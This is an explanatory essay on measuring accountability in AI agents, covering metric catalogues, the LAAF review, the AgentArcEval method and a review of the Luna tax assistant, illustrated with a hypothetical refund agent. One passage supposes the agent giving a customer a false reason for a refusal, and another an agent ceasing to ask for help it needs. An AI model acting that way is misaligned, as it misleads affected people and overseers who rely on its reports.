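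System provenance and logging would measure whether the shop can reconstruct what the whole system looked like at a given time and how it came to be that way. Xia and colleagues want logs of prompts, responses, incidents and configuration changes, and a record of the human decisions that shaped the system. The evidence might be a log entry showing that a named manager raised the approval threshold from $100 to $200 in March, with her reasons.

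For incident reporting and response, investors ask whether the company has a clear process for informing people outside it about serious AI incidents. Xia and colleagues also want reporting channels that are easy to find, a way to rate severity, an investigation, corrective action and a way to pass the lessons on to developers. The evidence for all this is a record, written after the incident, of what happened, what the company did and when, and who was responsible.

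That record need not include a payment to the customer. Xia and colleagues include compensation in their definition of redressability, but neither of their two metrics for it measures compensation. Built-in redundancy is an especially odd choice of metric. Their example is Tesla's driving system, which has two chips that must agree on a decision. This kind of redundancy can catch some errors, but a spare server for the refund agent would mostly keep it running during an outage, which doesn't help a customer whose claim it has refused. The time taken to resolve a complaint, which Alphinity and CSIRO list under contestability, is closer to a measure of redress.

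### What a "yes" can show

Xia and colleagues say their metrics are mostly binary and may miss much of the complexity of AI systems. They hope later versions will score how well a process works.

AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, has a checklist in which each item states a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that would validate the process. A "Yes" means that documentary evidence of implementation exists. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* has 85 process checks, with 32 marked "Yes" and 29 marked "No".

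Suppose two shops run the same refund agent. Both have an online form for reporting AI incidents, a severity scale and a template for the final report, so both can truthfully say they have a process for reporting incidents. At one shop, reports go to a mailbox that a compliance officer checks on working mornings, and she has to ask the developers to change any settings. At the other, reports alert an on-call employee at any hour, and she can disable the payment tool herself.

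At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a fraudster finds a way to collect a $190 refund every ten minutes, and someone at the bank immediately reports it to both shops. The on-call shop stops payments within half an hour, after three refunds, and loses $570. The weekday shop's officer reads the report at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the developers disable the tool at noon, 66 hours after the fraud began. By then the shop has lost $75,240 in 396 refunds. Both shops then write the report that their process requires.

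The delay has three parts:

*time to stop* = *time to read* + *time to decide* + *time to act*

A yes-or-no metric sets no limit on any of them. Xia and colleagues want redress to be timely, but their considerations for this metric include no deadline. An architect could add one by writing a scenario with a response measure, such as payments stopping within 30 minutes of a report in 19 of 20 unannounced drills. The drills would include nights and weekends, and the weekday shop would fail any held on a Saturday.

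A "no" on a binary check is often more informative than a "yes". If an organization has no incident process, an auditor can be fairly sure that its staff will improvise when an incident occurs. Binary checks also take little effort, so they are a sensible way to decide where to look more closely.

Adding up the answers also hides which safeguards a company has. In a worked example, Alphinity and CSIRO give a consumer company 5 out of 10 for governance. The company gets a yes for having technology experience on its board and a no for tracking AI incidents and reporting them to management. A company with those two answers reversed would also score 5, though it would probably notice a faulty refund agent sooner. Alphinity and CSIRO then rate the company's accountability "Acceptable", partly because it has a risk management system that addresses serious incidents. An investor would want to know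 how that fits with the no for tracking and reporting AI incidents.

Replacing a yes-or-no question with a count doesn't necessarily make a metric more informative. For example, one of the framework's accountability metrics is the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. A company may report none because it prevented incidents, happened not to have any, or didn't disclose them.

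### What an architecture review can reach

Only logging and redundancy are mostly visible in the refund agent's architecture, and a reviewer would still want to see the running system before believing that the logs are complete.

Four other metrics are partly visible in the design. The $200 approval threshold reflects a tolerance for risk, but the reviewer needs the shop's policy to know whether anyone chose it deliberately. The design shows whether the agent records which policy document it retrieved and which model version it used, but the supplier holds the model's training history. The reviewer can find the incident form and the control that disables payments, but the difference between the two shops lay in a staff rota and in who had permission to use that control.

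The remaining five concern the organisation. No diagram or source file shows whether employees understood their training or whether the governance committee has ever rejected a proposal.

A designer can include some organisational facts in the system's records. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident ledger that links technical events, such as the deployment of a new model, to approvals and waivers. They also supply open-source software for it. The ledger would record the refund agent's new threshold beside the approval of the manager who authorised it. A reviewer could then identify her without searching through the company's email, but could not tell from the entry whether she had considered the consequences.

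### The LAAF review of 2026

The catalogue did not settle the matter. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review from August 2026, searched five databases for work on accountability in applications of large language models. They covered January 2022 to March 2026 and kept 122 studies out of 4,512 records. They found four persistent gaps:

- Writers call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority to overrule the system.
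- Researchers share no metrics for accountability. The eight public benchmarks and similar resources that the review examined cover outputs or security, and none measures whether human review has any substance or whether incidents lead to change.
- Technical and governance researchers work largely apart.
- Few studies test whether human oversight stops harmful outputs or whether responding to an incident produces lasting change.

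The second gap is narrower than it sounds, because Xia and colleagues had proposed accountability metrics more than two years earlier. Agreement on which metrics to use and evidence that they work are still missing. The review could also have missed general work on accountability, because its search required a term for a particular field, such as healthcare or finance.

Rismani and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), found a similar imbalance in a different set of papers. They collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for AI ethics principles. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the remaining 10% or so covered responsibility and six other principles. Most measures applied to the model or its output. Few applied to a full system, and most of those concerned sustainability, such as total energy use. An architect who wants to measure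 accountability across a whole agent would find little in this collection.

Chaturvedi and colleagues combine their findings into LAAF, an accountability architecture whose layers are ordered by distance from the model. Each layer has at least one indicator and actors who must answer for that layer.

| Layer | Who answers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provenance | Model provider, or whoever fine-tuned the model | Completeness of disclosures about the model and its training |
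| Application logic and guardrails | Application developer and deploying organisation | Share of outputs with citations and a statement of uncertainty |
| Human oversight and review | Deploying organisation and the professional who reviews outputs | Override rate, review time, reasons for the type of review chosen |
| Governance, audit and redress | Deploying organisation | Incident closure rate, completion of audit cycles |

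The layers help show where accountability can fail. A shop can instruct its own developers and reviewers, but it cannot order its model supplier to disclose more than the contract or the law requires. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability fails most often at this boundary between shop and supplier.

Several of the indicators have the same weakness as the catalogue's metrics. The weekday shop and the on-call shop could both close every incident by the end of the month and report a closure rate of 100%. A low override rate may mean that the agent decides well or that employees approve everything. Chaturvedi and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that a governance committee can exist and meet with no record that it ever changed a deployment decision. They want to measure whether review changes outputs and whether incidents lead to recorded changes in the system, but say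 no instrument for either exists yet.

They call LAAF a "synthesis of the surveyed evidence rather than a validated artefact", and say it would count against the framework if a deployment had every layer in place but remained unaccountable in a way the framework could not diagnose. Their example is a dispute about the decision rule itself. The refund shop might refuse every claim on an opened box, log each refusal perfectly and have an employee review it against the policy, but nobody would have to justify the policy to customers who think it is unfair.

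LAAF also excludes agents. It assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an agent may finish an action before anyone can review it. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that an extension to agents would trace actions rather than text, replace output review with advance authorisation and limits on the agent's actions, and provide ways to interrupt the agent and reverse its actions. The refund agent already needs advance approval for payments above $200, but no one reviews a $190 refund until the money has gone. A daily refund limit of $500 per customer would have blocked the fraudster's third payment.

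## An evaluation method with eleven scenarios for agents

Chaturvedi and colleagues left agents for future work, but a method for reviewing agent architectures already existed. In October 2025, Lu, Zhao and colleagues published AgentArcEval, an adaptation of ATAM with a catalogue of eleven general scenarios. A team rewrites these as concrete "context scenarios" for its own agent.

### Why ATAM needed changing

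An ATAM review relies on the architect to explain how the design will respond to an event. With an agent, the architect can explain only part of that response. The refund agent breaks a claim into tasks after reading it, so nobody can say in advance whether it will check the policy before the order or skip the policy altogether.

The agent also makes some trade-offs itself. In a conventional system, architects decide at the design stage how much speed to give up for accuracy. On a busy evening, the refund agent might decide whether to search a customer's earlier claims, which takes a few seconds and could change the outcome. A reviewer can't examine every such choice, only the limits on them.

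Agents also change after deployment. The shop may switch to a newer model, and the agent's memory grows with each claim, so an accurate review may be out of date within a few months.

Lu and colleagues based their work partly on a systematic literature review of 119 studies, selected from 1,080 search results. They combined situations from the literature with others from three deployed agent projects.

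### The steps of a review

1. The evaluators establish what the agent is for and who uses it.
2. They review its governance needs, meaning the laws, standards and principles that apply to it.
3. They turn the goals and governance needs into quality requirements and guardrail requirements.
4. They go through the current architecture with the people who know it, noting its components, design decisions and existing guardrails.
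5. They write context scenarios based on the requirements.
6. They rank the scenarios by importance, potential impact and risk, and relevance to the agent's goals.
7. They analyse how well the architecture handles the scenarios, using whatever design documents, diagrams, logs, test results and checklists are available.
8. They recommend improvements, such as a different design decision or an extra component.
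9. After launch, they monitor the running agent for new risks.
10. They periodically update and re-rank the scenarios, then repeat the analysis and improvement steps.

Steps 5 to 8 take place at design time, and the last two at runtime. Most of the design-time work would be familiar to an ATAM evaluator. The main additions are the governance review, the guardrail requirements and the work after launch. None of the steps specifically addresses the trade-offs that an agent makes itself, although these were a reason for changing ATAM. A team would have to write a scenario about them or hope that monitoring reveals them.

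Laws and principles enter the evaluation at step 2. Suppose a standard says that people must be able to challenge an AI system's decisions. At step 3, the shop turns this into a quality requirement (contestability) and a guardrail requirement that every refusal include a link to an appeal form. At step 5, the evaluators write a scenario about an appeal, and at step 7 they check the design against the scenario and the standard.

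A principle is most likely to be lost at step 3. The scenarios come from the requirements, so if nobody turns a legal duty into a requirement, no scenario will test it. The check against regulations at step 7 might catch the omission, but only if the evaluators return to the original list of duties.

The agent's own team or outsiders, such as external auditors, can run the review. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this choice for deployed AI systems in general. The operator usually has the most complete data about how a system performs but may also have an interest in the result. An outside auditor of the refund agent has less reason to be lenient but depends on the shop for its logs. Lin and colleagues don't dismiss evaluations by operators, but they want operators to disclose their definitions, data access and assumptions,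 and independent researchers to repeat the work where they can.

### The catalogue

Lu and colleagues chose eleven quality attributes that they considered critical to AI systems and consistent with responsible-AI principles, and kept one example scenario for each. Each scenario had to describe a situation that had occurred in a real deployment of an agent, and the evaluators had to be able to write it in the six-part format so that they could verify the outcome objectively.

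| Attribute | Stimulus | Response | Response measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A user sets a goal, or the agent suggests one | The agent achieves it accurately, using its plans, memory, tools and knowledge | Accuracy of the result in relation to the user's expectation |
| Adaptability | Feedback or evaluation results arrive | The agent updates its memory, which can change later plans | Rate of successful adaptations; time to adapt |
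| Efficiency | A request resembles earlier work | The agent reuses stored results or workflows | Response time; cost |
| Privacy | A user, model, tool or other agent supplies sensitive data | The system anonymises, encrypts or otherwise protects the data | Percentage of sensitive data protected |
| Security | Someone attacks or attempts unauthorised access, or a vulnerability comes to light | The agent detects the threat, blocks or isolates it, logs it and alerts people | Time to detect a vulnerability; time to recover from an attack |
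| Fairness | A result or a user shows bias | The agent identifies the problem and reduces it | Bias detection rate; mitigation success rate |
| Availability | A tool fails, data are poor or something else interrupts the agent | The agent retries, switches tools, falls back or asks a human | Exception resolution rate; mean recovery time; task success rate; uptime |
| Observability | Someone requests a real-time diagnosis | The agent logs each traceable unit of work, such as a plan or tool call | Log granularity and completeness |
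| Transparency | Someone asks how the agent produced a result | The agent discloses that an AI produced it and explains it | Percentage of users who can understand the explanation; time to deliver it |
| Safety | An event could make the agent behave harmfully or in unintended ways | The agent detects the threat and triggers a safety mechanism | Threat detection rate; percentage of unsafe events avoided; percentage needing human intervention; time to mitigate |
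| Contestability | Someone thinks a decision is wrong or unethical | The agent explains it, and the person can challenge it | Time to resolve; percentage of contested decisions meaningfully corrected |

The general scenarios contain no pass marks because each team is meant to add its own. But the six-part format doesn't make an outcome objective. For example, the accuracy measure compares the result with the user's expectation, and a customer with a fraudulent claim expects to receive money. If the shop applied this measure literally, a correct refusal would lower the agent's score.

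#### Transparency

The source is a user or external auditor who wants to understand an intermediate or final result. The environment is any situation in which they need to understand it, and the artefact is the whole agent. In its response, the agent discloses that an AI produced the result and explains it in terms a person can follow. The explanation covers how the agent understood the goal, what it planned, what it retrieved from memory and other sources, which tools and other agents it chose, and how it carried out the work.

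This scenario includes disclosure only after someone asks for an explanation. A customer who believes a human read her claim may never ask, so the shop also needs a scenario that begins when the agent sends its first message.

Customers can also understand an explanation that is false. Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim because it retrieved last year's policy, then tells the customer that her photographs were unclear. If every customer understood such answers, the agent would score 100%. To test for this, the shop could ask a reviewer to compare a sample of explanations with the logs and count how many give the reason the logs support.

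#### Safety

Here the source is a user, an external system or an internal monitor that detects potentially unsafe behaviour. The environment is safety-critical. The artefacts are workflow execution and the prompt optimiser, a component that refines instructions before the model receives them. The agent may refuse an unsafe goal, stop an operation, switch to a safe fallback mode, isolate a faulty component, activate a guardrail or alert a human.

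The scenario therefore starts when a problem is detected. When the fraudster collected $190 every ten minutes, each payment looked ordinary and stayed below the approval threshold, so the agent had no reason to respond until the bank reported a problem. The shop could instead write a context scenario that starts with the first fraudulent payment. The time to mitigate would then include the hours before anyone noticed, when most of the money can be lost.

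The percentage of events needing human intervention is hard to interpret. It would fall if the agent handled more threats safely by itself, but also if it stopped asking for help that it needed.

#### Contestability

The source is a user or other stakeholder who wants to question a decision. The environment is a setting where people must be able to do so, especially high-stakes fields such as healthcare, law, finance and public services. The artefacts are workflow execution and the agent's memory. The agent explains in detail how it reached the outcome, and the person can submit counter-evidence, reject or correct the result, or request a human review.

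The artefacts leave out the human reviewer, who needs the authority to overturn a refusal. A low correction rate might mean that the reviewer lacks this authority or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The shop could check by having someone who doesn't know the original decisions judge 50 rejected appeals, then comparing the results.

Counter-evidence also can't help a customer who objects to the refund policy itself. The stimulus covers decisions people consider unethical, so the shop would need a reviewer who can question the policy as well as how it is applied.

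### The missing accountability scenario

Accountability is not among the eleven attributes. Zhu and colleagues classify it as a governance matter, but this doesn't easily explain the omission, because they classify transparency and contestability the same way and the catalogue includes both. Neither of the two conditions for including a scenario seems to rule accountability out.

Accountability seems to need its own scenario, even if the shop can see what the agent did, explain it and let people challenge it. For the ten fraudulent refunds of $190, observability would give the shop a complete list of payments. Transparency would show that the agent made each one because the claim looked valid and the amount was below $200. Contestability would do nothing, because the fraudster has no complaint. None of the three requires the shop to find out who decided to compare each payment with the threshold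 separately, or to ask that person why.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as "the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility", and treats auditability as the system property that makes this possible. The three scenarios cover much of what is needed to determine compliance, provided the logs also show which rules applied, but they don't cover assigning responsibility.

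Chaturvedi and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider literature. They sort accountability mechanisms into four types: technical controls, human oversight, organisational governance, and documentation and traceability. Observability and transparency deal mainly with documentation, and contestability adds some human oversight. Organisational governance is largely absent.

A twelfth scenario for the refund agent could look like this, again with invented figures.

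| Part | Accountability scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | The shop's head of finance or an outside auditor |
| Stimulus | She finds a loss, although no single payment broke a rule |
| Environment | Up to a year later, when the people who configured the agent may have left |
| Artefact | The agent's logs, the record of approved settings, and the shop's list of roles |
| Response | She identifies the decisions that contributed, who approved them and who now answers for them; that person explains the decisions to someone who can impose consequences |
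| Response measure | In at least 9 of 10 rehearsed losses, she names the right people within two working days, and within 20 days the file contains their explanation and a decision about remedies or sanctions |

The scenario fits the six-part format, although Lu and colleagues' first condition would also require a real case. An architect would have to record the approval of settings, because logs of the agent's actions alone would fail the test. The scenario can't establish whether the consequences were fair or whether the manager took the explanation seriously, so an auditor would have to read some of the files.

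### Measures that need a running system

Hardly any of the catalogue's measures can produce a result before the agent exists. Souza and Machado propose observing an agent's behaviour, tracing it to the responsible component and then choosing a metric. If the refund agent sometimes pays the same claim twice, for example, an engineer might trace the fault to its memory and count duplicate payments per thousand claims. This order makes sense, but it requires a running agent.

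A reviewer who has only the design documents can estimate response time and cost by adding up the expected model and tool calls, but can't measure how complete the logs are.

A prototype allows many more measurements. The shop can test accuracy on old claims with known answers, plant card numbers to see whether the privacy filter removes them, and ask volunteers to read explanations. It can also stage an attack and time the response. Uptime and the time taken to resolve real appeals can be measured only in live operation, because both depend on actual demand and on the people working that day.

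A vendor who reports that its agent "passed" before launch should therefore say which response measures anyone has actually calculated.

### Measures without a usable denominator

Some of the measures remain difficult even when the agent is running. To calculate the percentage of unsafe events avoided, the shop has to know about all the unsafe events:

*share avoided* = *S* / (*S* + *K* + *U*)

*S* is the number of unsafe events that the safeguards stopped, *K* is the number they missed that were later discovered, and *U* is the number they missed that were never discovered. For example, if the safeguards block 45 fraudulent refunds and the shop later discovers five more, the safeguards stopped 90% if there were no others, but 45% if another 50 went unnoticed.

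The usual calculation leaves out *U*, so poor detection raises the score. A shop that stopped investigating suspicious payments would no longer discover the five frauds, and its reported score would rise from 90% to 100%. The threat detection rate, the bias detection rate and the percentage of sensitive data protected have the same problem. For example, a filter can't count the names and card numbers it failed to recognise.

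Public incident data contain some of the failures but few of the successes, a different gap from that in the shop's own logs, which show *S* but not *U*. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which draws on public disclosures of agent failures, warns that controls that hold are seldom reported. The paper therefore rules out using its counts to estimate how well controls work.

Even complete counts need a measure of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three factors that raw incident counts mix together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. If complaints about the refund agent double in January, the agent may have become worse, the shop may have handled twice as many claims after Christmas,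 or a new complaint button may have made reporting easier. The framework is meant to estimate trends in harm and exposure separately. The paper reports that current public data, though imperfect, allowed a meaningful analysis in a demonstration on conversational AI and self-harm.

Lin and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Companies testing them in California reported "disengagements", but each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so the numbers couldn't be used to rank the companies fairly. A later study of Waymo's cars allowed a better comparison because it covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver and compared the crashes with human benchmarks. But severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

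Agents have no obvious denominator for failure rates, such as the mile. If the refund agent handles 10,000 claims, 40 of them fraudulent, and pays ten of the fraudulent ones, its failure rate is 0.1% of all claims or 25% of fraudulent claims. The first figure helps the shop budget for losses, and the second describes how well the agent resists fraud. A team should choose the denominator when it writes the scenario, before it knows which figure looks better.

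*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a failure occurs, *P(F)*, from the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, *P(H|F, A)*. The percentage of unsafe events avoided concerns *P(H|F, A)*. To measure the two probabilities separately, the paper recommends tests with known error rates before deployment, or logs of near misses, which are failures caught before the system acted. Near-miss logs supply only *S*, however. The paper also recommends reporting a range when incidents may be missing. The shop could report 45% to 90% if it had good reason to believe that at most 50 frauds had gone unnoticed.

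If the shop plants the test cases itself, it knows how many there are. It could mix 200 fraudulent claims into a test set and require the safeguards to stop at least 190 before payment. This would replace "percentage of unsafe events avoided" with a narrower measure that the shop can calculate. The result would apply only to frauds like those in the test, so the shop would need to add new types as it discovered them.

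### Language models as review assistants

Repeating the review throughout an agent's life could be expensive, and several teams have tested whether language models can do some of the work.

In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) used reports from nine student teams that had applied ATAM in a university course, but discarded two teams' work because the scenarios were poor. They gave the other reports to Microsoft Copilot and asked it for risks, sensitivity points, trade-offs and a final selection of scenarios. Copilot generally found more than the students, and its selection differed greatly from theirs in only 4 of 30 cases. But the study had no expert answers for comparison, so the extra risks Copilot found may or may not have been useful.

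In *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with experts. The students evaluated the move of an ordering and delivery system from a single large application to microservices, which are small services that run separately. Two of the researchers, who had more than 20 years' experience, did the same exercise, and a third checked their work.

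The experts' summary contained only two risks across security, reliability, performance and availability. Copilot tended to find a risk in almost every scenario, regardless of its importance, and the researchers disregarded several of these risks. Yet for one team, Copilot left out two scenarios that the students had marked as risky. The researchers concluded that language models outperform people, in this case mostly students, at generating candidate risks but not necessarily at evaluating them.

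The researchers also introduced a severity scale from 0 to 3, but Copilot rated the risks it had found itself. For one team, the researchers gave the students' concern about encryption performance a 1, while Copilot gave its own version a 3. The expert comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers built it by refining scenarios from the two best student teams. The study used one tool, and another tool or different prompts could have produced different results. Copilot's answers for one team's work also varied between the two papers, from two sensitivity points in the first to five in the second.

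Kakran and colleagues found the same excess of minor risks when their team of agents reviewed 39 published cases, 18 of them with ATAM. Two of the researchers rated the reviews for relevance and completeness, but the headline scores for these two measures come from different models and different review methods. On the ATAM cases, completeness ranged from only 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5. For a military wargame, the agents did raise a sensible concern that the original human evaluators had not recorded, about the time and cost of realistic missile simulations. Kakran and colleagues recommend such systems as drafting tools, with an architect to delete unimportant scenarios and write the final recommendations.

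Lack of textbook knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tested 11 models using a set of 2,154 multiple-choice questions on software architecture, 40 of which were set aside as examples. Without examples in the prompt, the models averaged 98.2% on quality attributes but 89.5% on architectural solutions, which involve connecting a design choice with its effects. On the solutions questions, average accuracy fell from about 95% for the shortest to about 86% for the longest. Real reviews involve far longer documents and don't provide four answers to choose from.

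None of these studies tested models on reviewing an AI agent's architecture, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. For now, a model seems most useful at step 5 of AgentArcEval, because a missed scenario does more harm than a bad one, which is easy to delete. A model could draft 50 scenarios for the refund agent in a few minutes. People who handle complaints could then remove most of them and add undocumented problems, such as the mailbox that nobody reads at weekends.

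The quality of the documents also affects how reliable the draft is. *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026) compared how two older open models and two human architects rated the documentation of two software projects on 25 statements. The models agreed with the architects more closely on the better-documented project. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, teams with poor documentation would get the least reliable help.

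## The review of a tax assistant called Luna

Lu and colleagues tried AgentArcEval on Luna, a commercial product from the Sydney company Empathetic AI. If an accountant asks how capital gains tax applies to the sale of a client's rental property, Luna drafts a recommendation that cites the Australian Taxation Office's legal database. The product is for accountants and small and medium-sized businesses, according to the National AI Centre's *Empathetic AI*, an entry in a government directory of AI companies.

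Luna classifies the topic of a question and places it in a prompt template. It then searches legislation, which sets the general rules, and private rulings, in which the tax office tells a particular taxpayer how those rules apply. A language model, GPT-4o at the time of the review, writes the answer from the search results.

Luna counts as an agent because it plans searches and uses tools to carry them out, but the review doesn't describe it lodging tax returns or moving money. Its likely failures are bad advice and leaked client data, and an accountant can read the advice before passing it on. The case is therefore weak evidence about agents that act before a person reviews the decision, as the refund agent does with payments under $200.

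### From ten commitments to seven attributes

The evaluators used the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) for the governance review. Its ten "guardrails" are commitments by an organisation, not software components. The evaluators considered guardrails 3 to 9 relevant, then worked with Luna's team to choose seven quality attributes. They don't show which guardrail led to which attribute, so the last column of this table is a reconstruction.

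| Guardrail | Commitment | Closest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Protect AI systems and manage data quality and provenance | Privacy; accuracy |
| 4 | Test before deployment and monitor afterwards | Accuracy; observability |
| 5 | Enable human control or intervention | Contestability, in part |
| 6 | Tell users about AI decisions, interactions and content | Transparency |
| 7 | Let affected people challenge uses and outcomes | Contestability |
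| 8 | Share information along the supply chain | Transparency, in part |
| 9 | Keep records so that outsiders can assess compliance | Observability |

The other two attributes, adaptability and efficiency, seem to come from the product's goals.

The evaluators left out guardrail 1 (accountability), guardrail 2 (risk management) and guardrail 10 (consulting stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness). They give no reason. Perhaps they thought these concerned the company more than the architecture, but that would not explain why Luna's seven attributes also omit the parts about accountability in the guardrails they kept. In *The 10 guardrails*, the department's full text, guardrail 5 includes giving a competent person accountability for each AI system and enough authority to intervene. Guardrail 7 includes appointing someone to oversee complaints, and guardrail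 9 includes recording who is accountable.

Luna's contestability scenario is also narrower than Guardrail 7, because it covers only the tax professional who uses Luna and not everyone the system affects. A client who pays too much tax because of Luna's advice would have to notice the error and persuade the tax professional to contest it.

The government has since replaced the standard. On 21 October 2025, six days before the date on the AgentArcEval paper, it published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices. The department now marks the old standard "no longer in use" and directs readers to the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, which incorporates the newer guidance. Some people at Data61, where most of the evaluators worked, already knew about the change. According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National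 AI Centre (NAIC)*, another Data61 group had spent the previous year helping to write the replacement.

The six practices include most of what the evaluators took from the standard, such as channels for challenging decisions, disclosure, testing and human control. A new review would still have to add scenarios, because Luna's do not test two parts of the practices. The first practice, deciding who is accountable, includes naming a specific person for every AI system, and the sixth includes points at which a human can pause, override, roll back or shut down the system.

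Luna's makers broke no rule by leaving these out, because the standard was voluntary. Its guardrails will not become compulsory soon either. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) report in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* that the government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in December 2025. But the standard's replacement exposes a weakness in AgentArcEval. The method's repeat cycle updates the scenarios and re-analyses the architecture but does not expressly return to the governance review, so a team could follow it for years using a withdrawn standard.

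### The four attributes left out

The evaluators dropped security, fairness, availability and safety from the catalogue's eleven attributes as less relevant to Luna's risks and priorities. Omitting security is the hardest choice to defend, because Guardrail 3 covers cybersecurity and the review added a memory and a detailed log, both of which can hold clients' financial details. These additions would give an attacker more to steal, but no scenario tests how Luna would respond to an attack.

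Without a fairness scenario, nobody has to check whether Luna gives worse advice to some groups of taxpayers, such as those with kinds of income that few private rulings cover. Leaving out availability is odd because two scenarios take place at the busiest time of the tax year, when an outage would do the most damage. Luna runs on infrastructure meant to be resilient, but a failure at the outside supplier of its language model could still stop it.

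Dropping safety is more reasonable for a system that only gives advice, since the accuracy scenario covers the most obvious harm. But that scenario doesn't cover when Luna should decline to answer. A safety scenario could have required Luna to refer an accountant with a difficult cross-border question to a specialist, which might help the accountant more than a fluent guess.

### Seven scenarios and what they changed

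The evaluators wrote one context scenario for each chosen attribute, and the project team confirmed the priorities.

| Attribute and priority | Event | Target | State before the review | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (high) | An accountant asks about capital gains tax on a rental property during tax season | 95% accuracy in giving relevant answers; 95% correct references | References and templates in place, but each ruling page stored as one block | Pages split by question; reranker and user profiles added |
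| Adaptability (medium) | A user or an automatic evaluator finds a mistake | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | No support | Memory for feedback |
| Efficiency (medium) | Someone repeats a question about vehicle deductions at peak filing time | Answer in under 1 second | No adequate support | Luna first checks its memory for a similar question |
| Transparency (high) | An accountant asks how Luna reached a recommendation | 95% of users understand the explanation; 95% of references correct | Answers already included reasoning | Detailed source list and the model's version |
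| Observability (medium) | An alert reports a rise in low user ratings on one topic | 100% of queries, responses and feedback logged | No support | Logging layer across all components |
| Contestability (high) | An accountant disputes advice on superannuation (retirement savings) | 100% of contested cases reviewed and resolved within 48 hours | Users could leave scores and comments | Memory also tracks how each case is resolved |
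| Privacy (high) | A user enters personal data, or Luna generates it | 99% of sensitive data filtered | Filter on users' prompts only | Guardrails across all components |

The accuracy analysis is the most detailed. Luna finds rulings by converting text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looking for those closest to the question. A single ruling page can answer several questions, so one embedding for the whole page mixes their meanings. The new design stores each question separately. A reranker then uses a language model to sort the retrieved passages by relevance. This makes each answer slower and more expensive, but the team decided the accuracy was worth it.

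In other cases the team chose the cheaper option. It decided against writing several versions of each prompt. It also rejected a knowledge graph, a database that stores the relationships between things such as questions and rules, because updating one every week would be expensive. Luna collects new private rulings weekly, although collecting them daily would be more accurate. These decisions are trade-off points in the ATAM sense, and a later reviewer can reconsider them if, for example, knowledge graphs become cheaper to maintain.

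Luna collected the legislation only once because it had not changed since, a decision that deserved more scrutiny. If Parliament amends the law, Luna will keep using the old text until someone repeats the collection, and the review includes no trigger for doing so. This also affects the efficiency change, because Luna is supposed to check an earlier answer against the latest law before reusing it but can only check it against the copy it has.

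### How good are the targets?

The targets are specific enough to test, which makes them better than a requirement like "Luna shall be accurate". But Luna could meet some of them and still have serious problems.

The 95% accuracy target refers to "relevant responses", but a relevant answer can be wrong. Experts could also disagree about whether Luna had met the target, because many tax questions have no single right answer. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024), from some of the same researchers, describes testing a tax assistant that is very probably Luna, and notes that advisory questions can have several valid answers depending on a client's strategy and appetite for risk.

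If 95% of references are correct, as the target requires, and errors are independent, an answer with five references has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of having them all right. Nearly one such answer in four would contain a bad citation, so an accountant might prefer a target for the share of answers with no bad citations.

The observability scenario starts with an alert that ratings are falling, but the required response is only to log everything. Luna could meet the target even if nobody read the alert or found the cause. A better measure would be the time a support engineer takes to identify the faulty component.

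Contestability has a proper deadline of 48 hours, unlike the incident-reporting metric in the catalogue by Xia and colleagues, but meeting it depends on having enough staff. Suppose two tax experts can each resolve ten disputes a day. If 60 arrive on one morning in tax season, the experts will resolve 40 within 48 hours and miss the deadline for the other 20, which the new memory can track but not resolve.

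### When complete logging stores what the filter missed

Luna's privacy and observability both improved on paper, but the two improvements conflict. Suppose 10,000 sensitive items, such as names, incomes and tax file numbers, pass through Luna in a month. A filter that catches 99% of them meets the privacy target but misses 100, and those 100 can end up in the log if Luna logs every query and response.

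They may end up there many times, because the new layer records the input and output of each component:

*copies stored* = *N* × (1 − *r*) × *c*

*N* is the number of sensitive items, *r* is the share the filter catches, and *c* is the number of log entries in which each missed item appears. If each missed item passes through five components and the layer logs it going into and coming out of each one, *c* is 10 and the log holds 1,000 copies.

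The order of the components matters even more. If the layer records the accountant's query before the filter cleans it, the log contains all 10,000 items, however good the filter is. Lu and colleagues do not specify the order, but "the input and output of each component", taken literally, would include the filter's input, which is the uncleaned query.

Guardrails on later components might catch some of what the first one misses. A second filter that caught 99% of the remaining 100 items would leave only one, but a designer shouldn't count on this, because filters that look for the same patterns tend to miss the same items, such as a surname that is also an ordinary word.

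Luna could therefore pass both scenarios and still accumulate confidential client data. Each scenario looks reasonable alone, and the evaluators analysed them one at a time. They discussed several trade-offs between accuracy and cost but not the one between these two scenarios, although finding such conflicts is the main purpose of ATAM.

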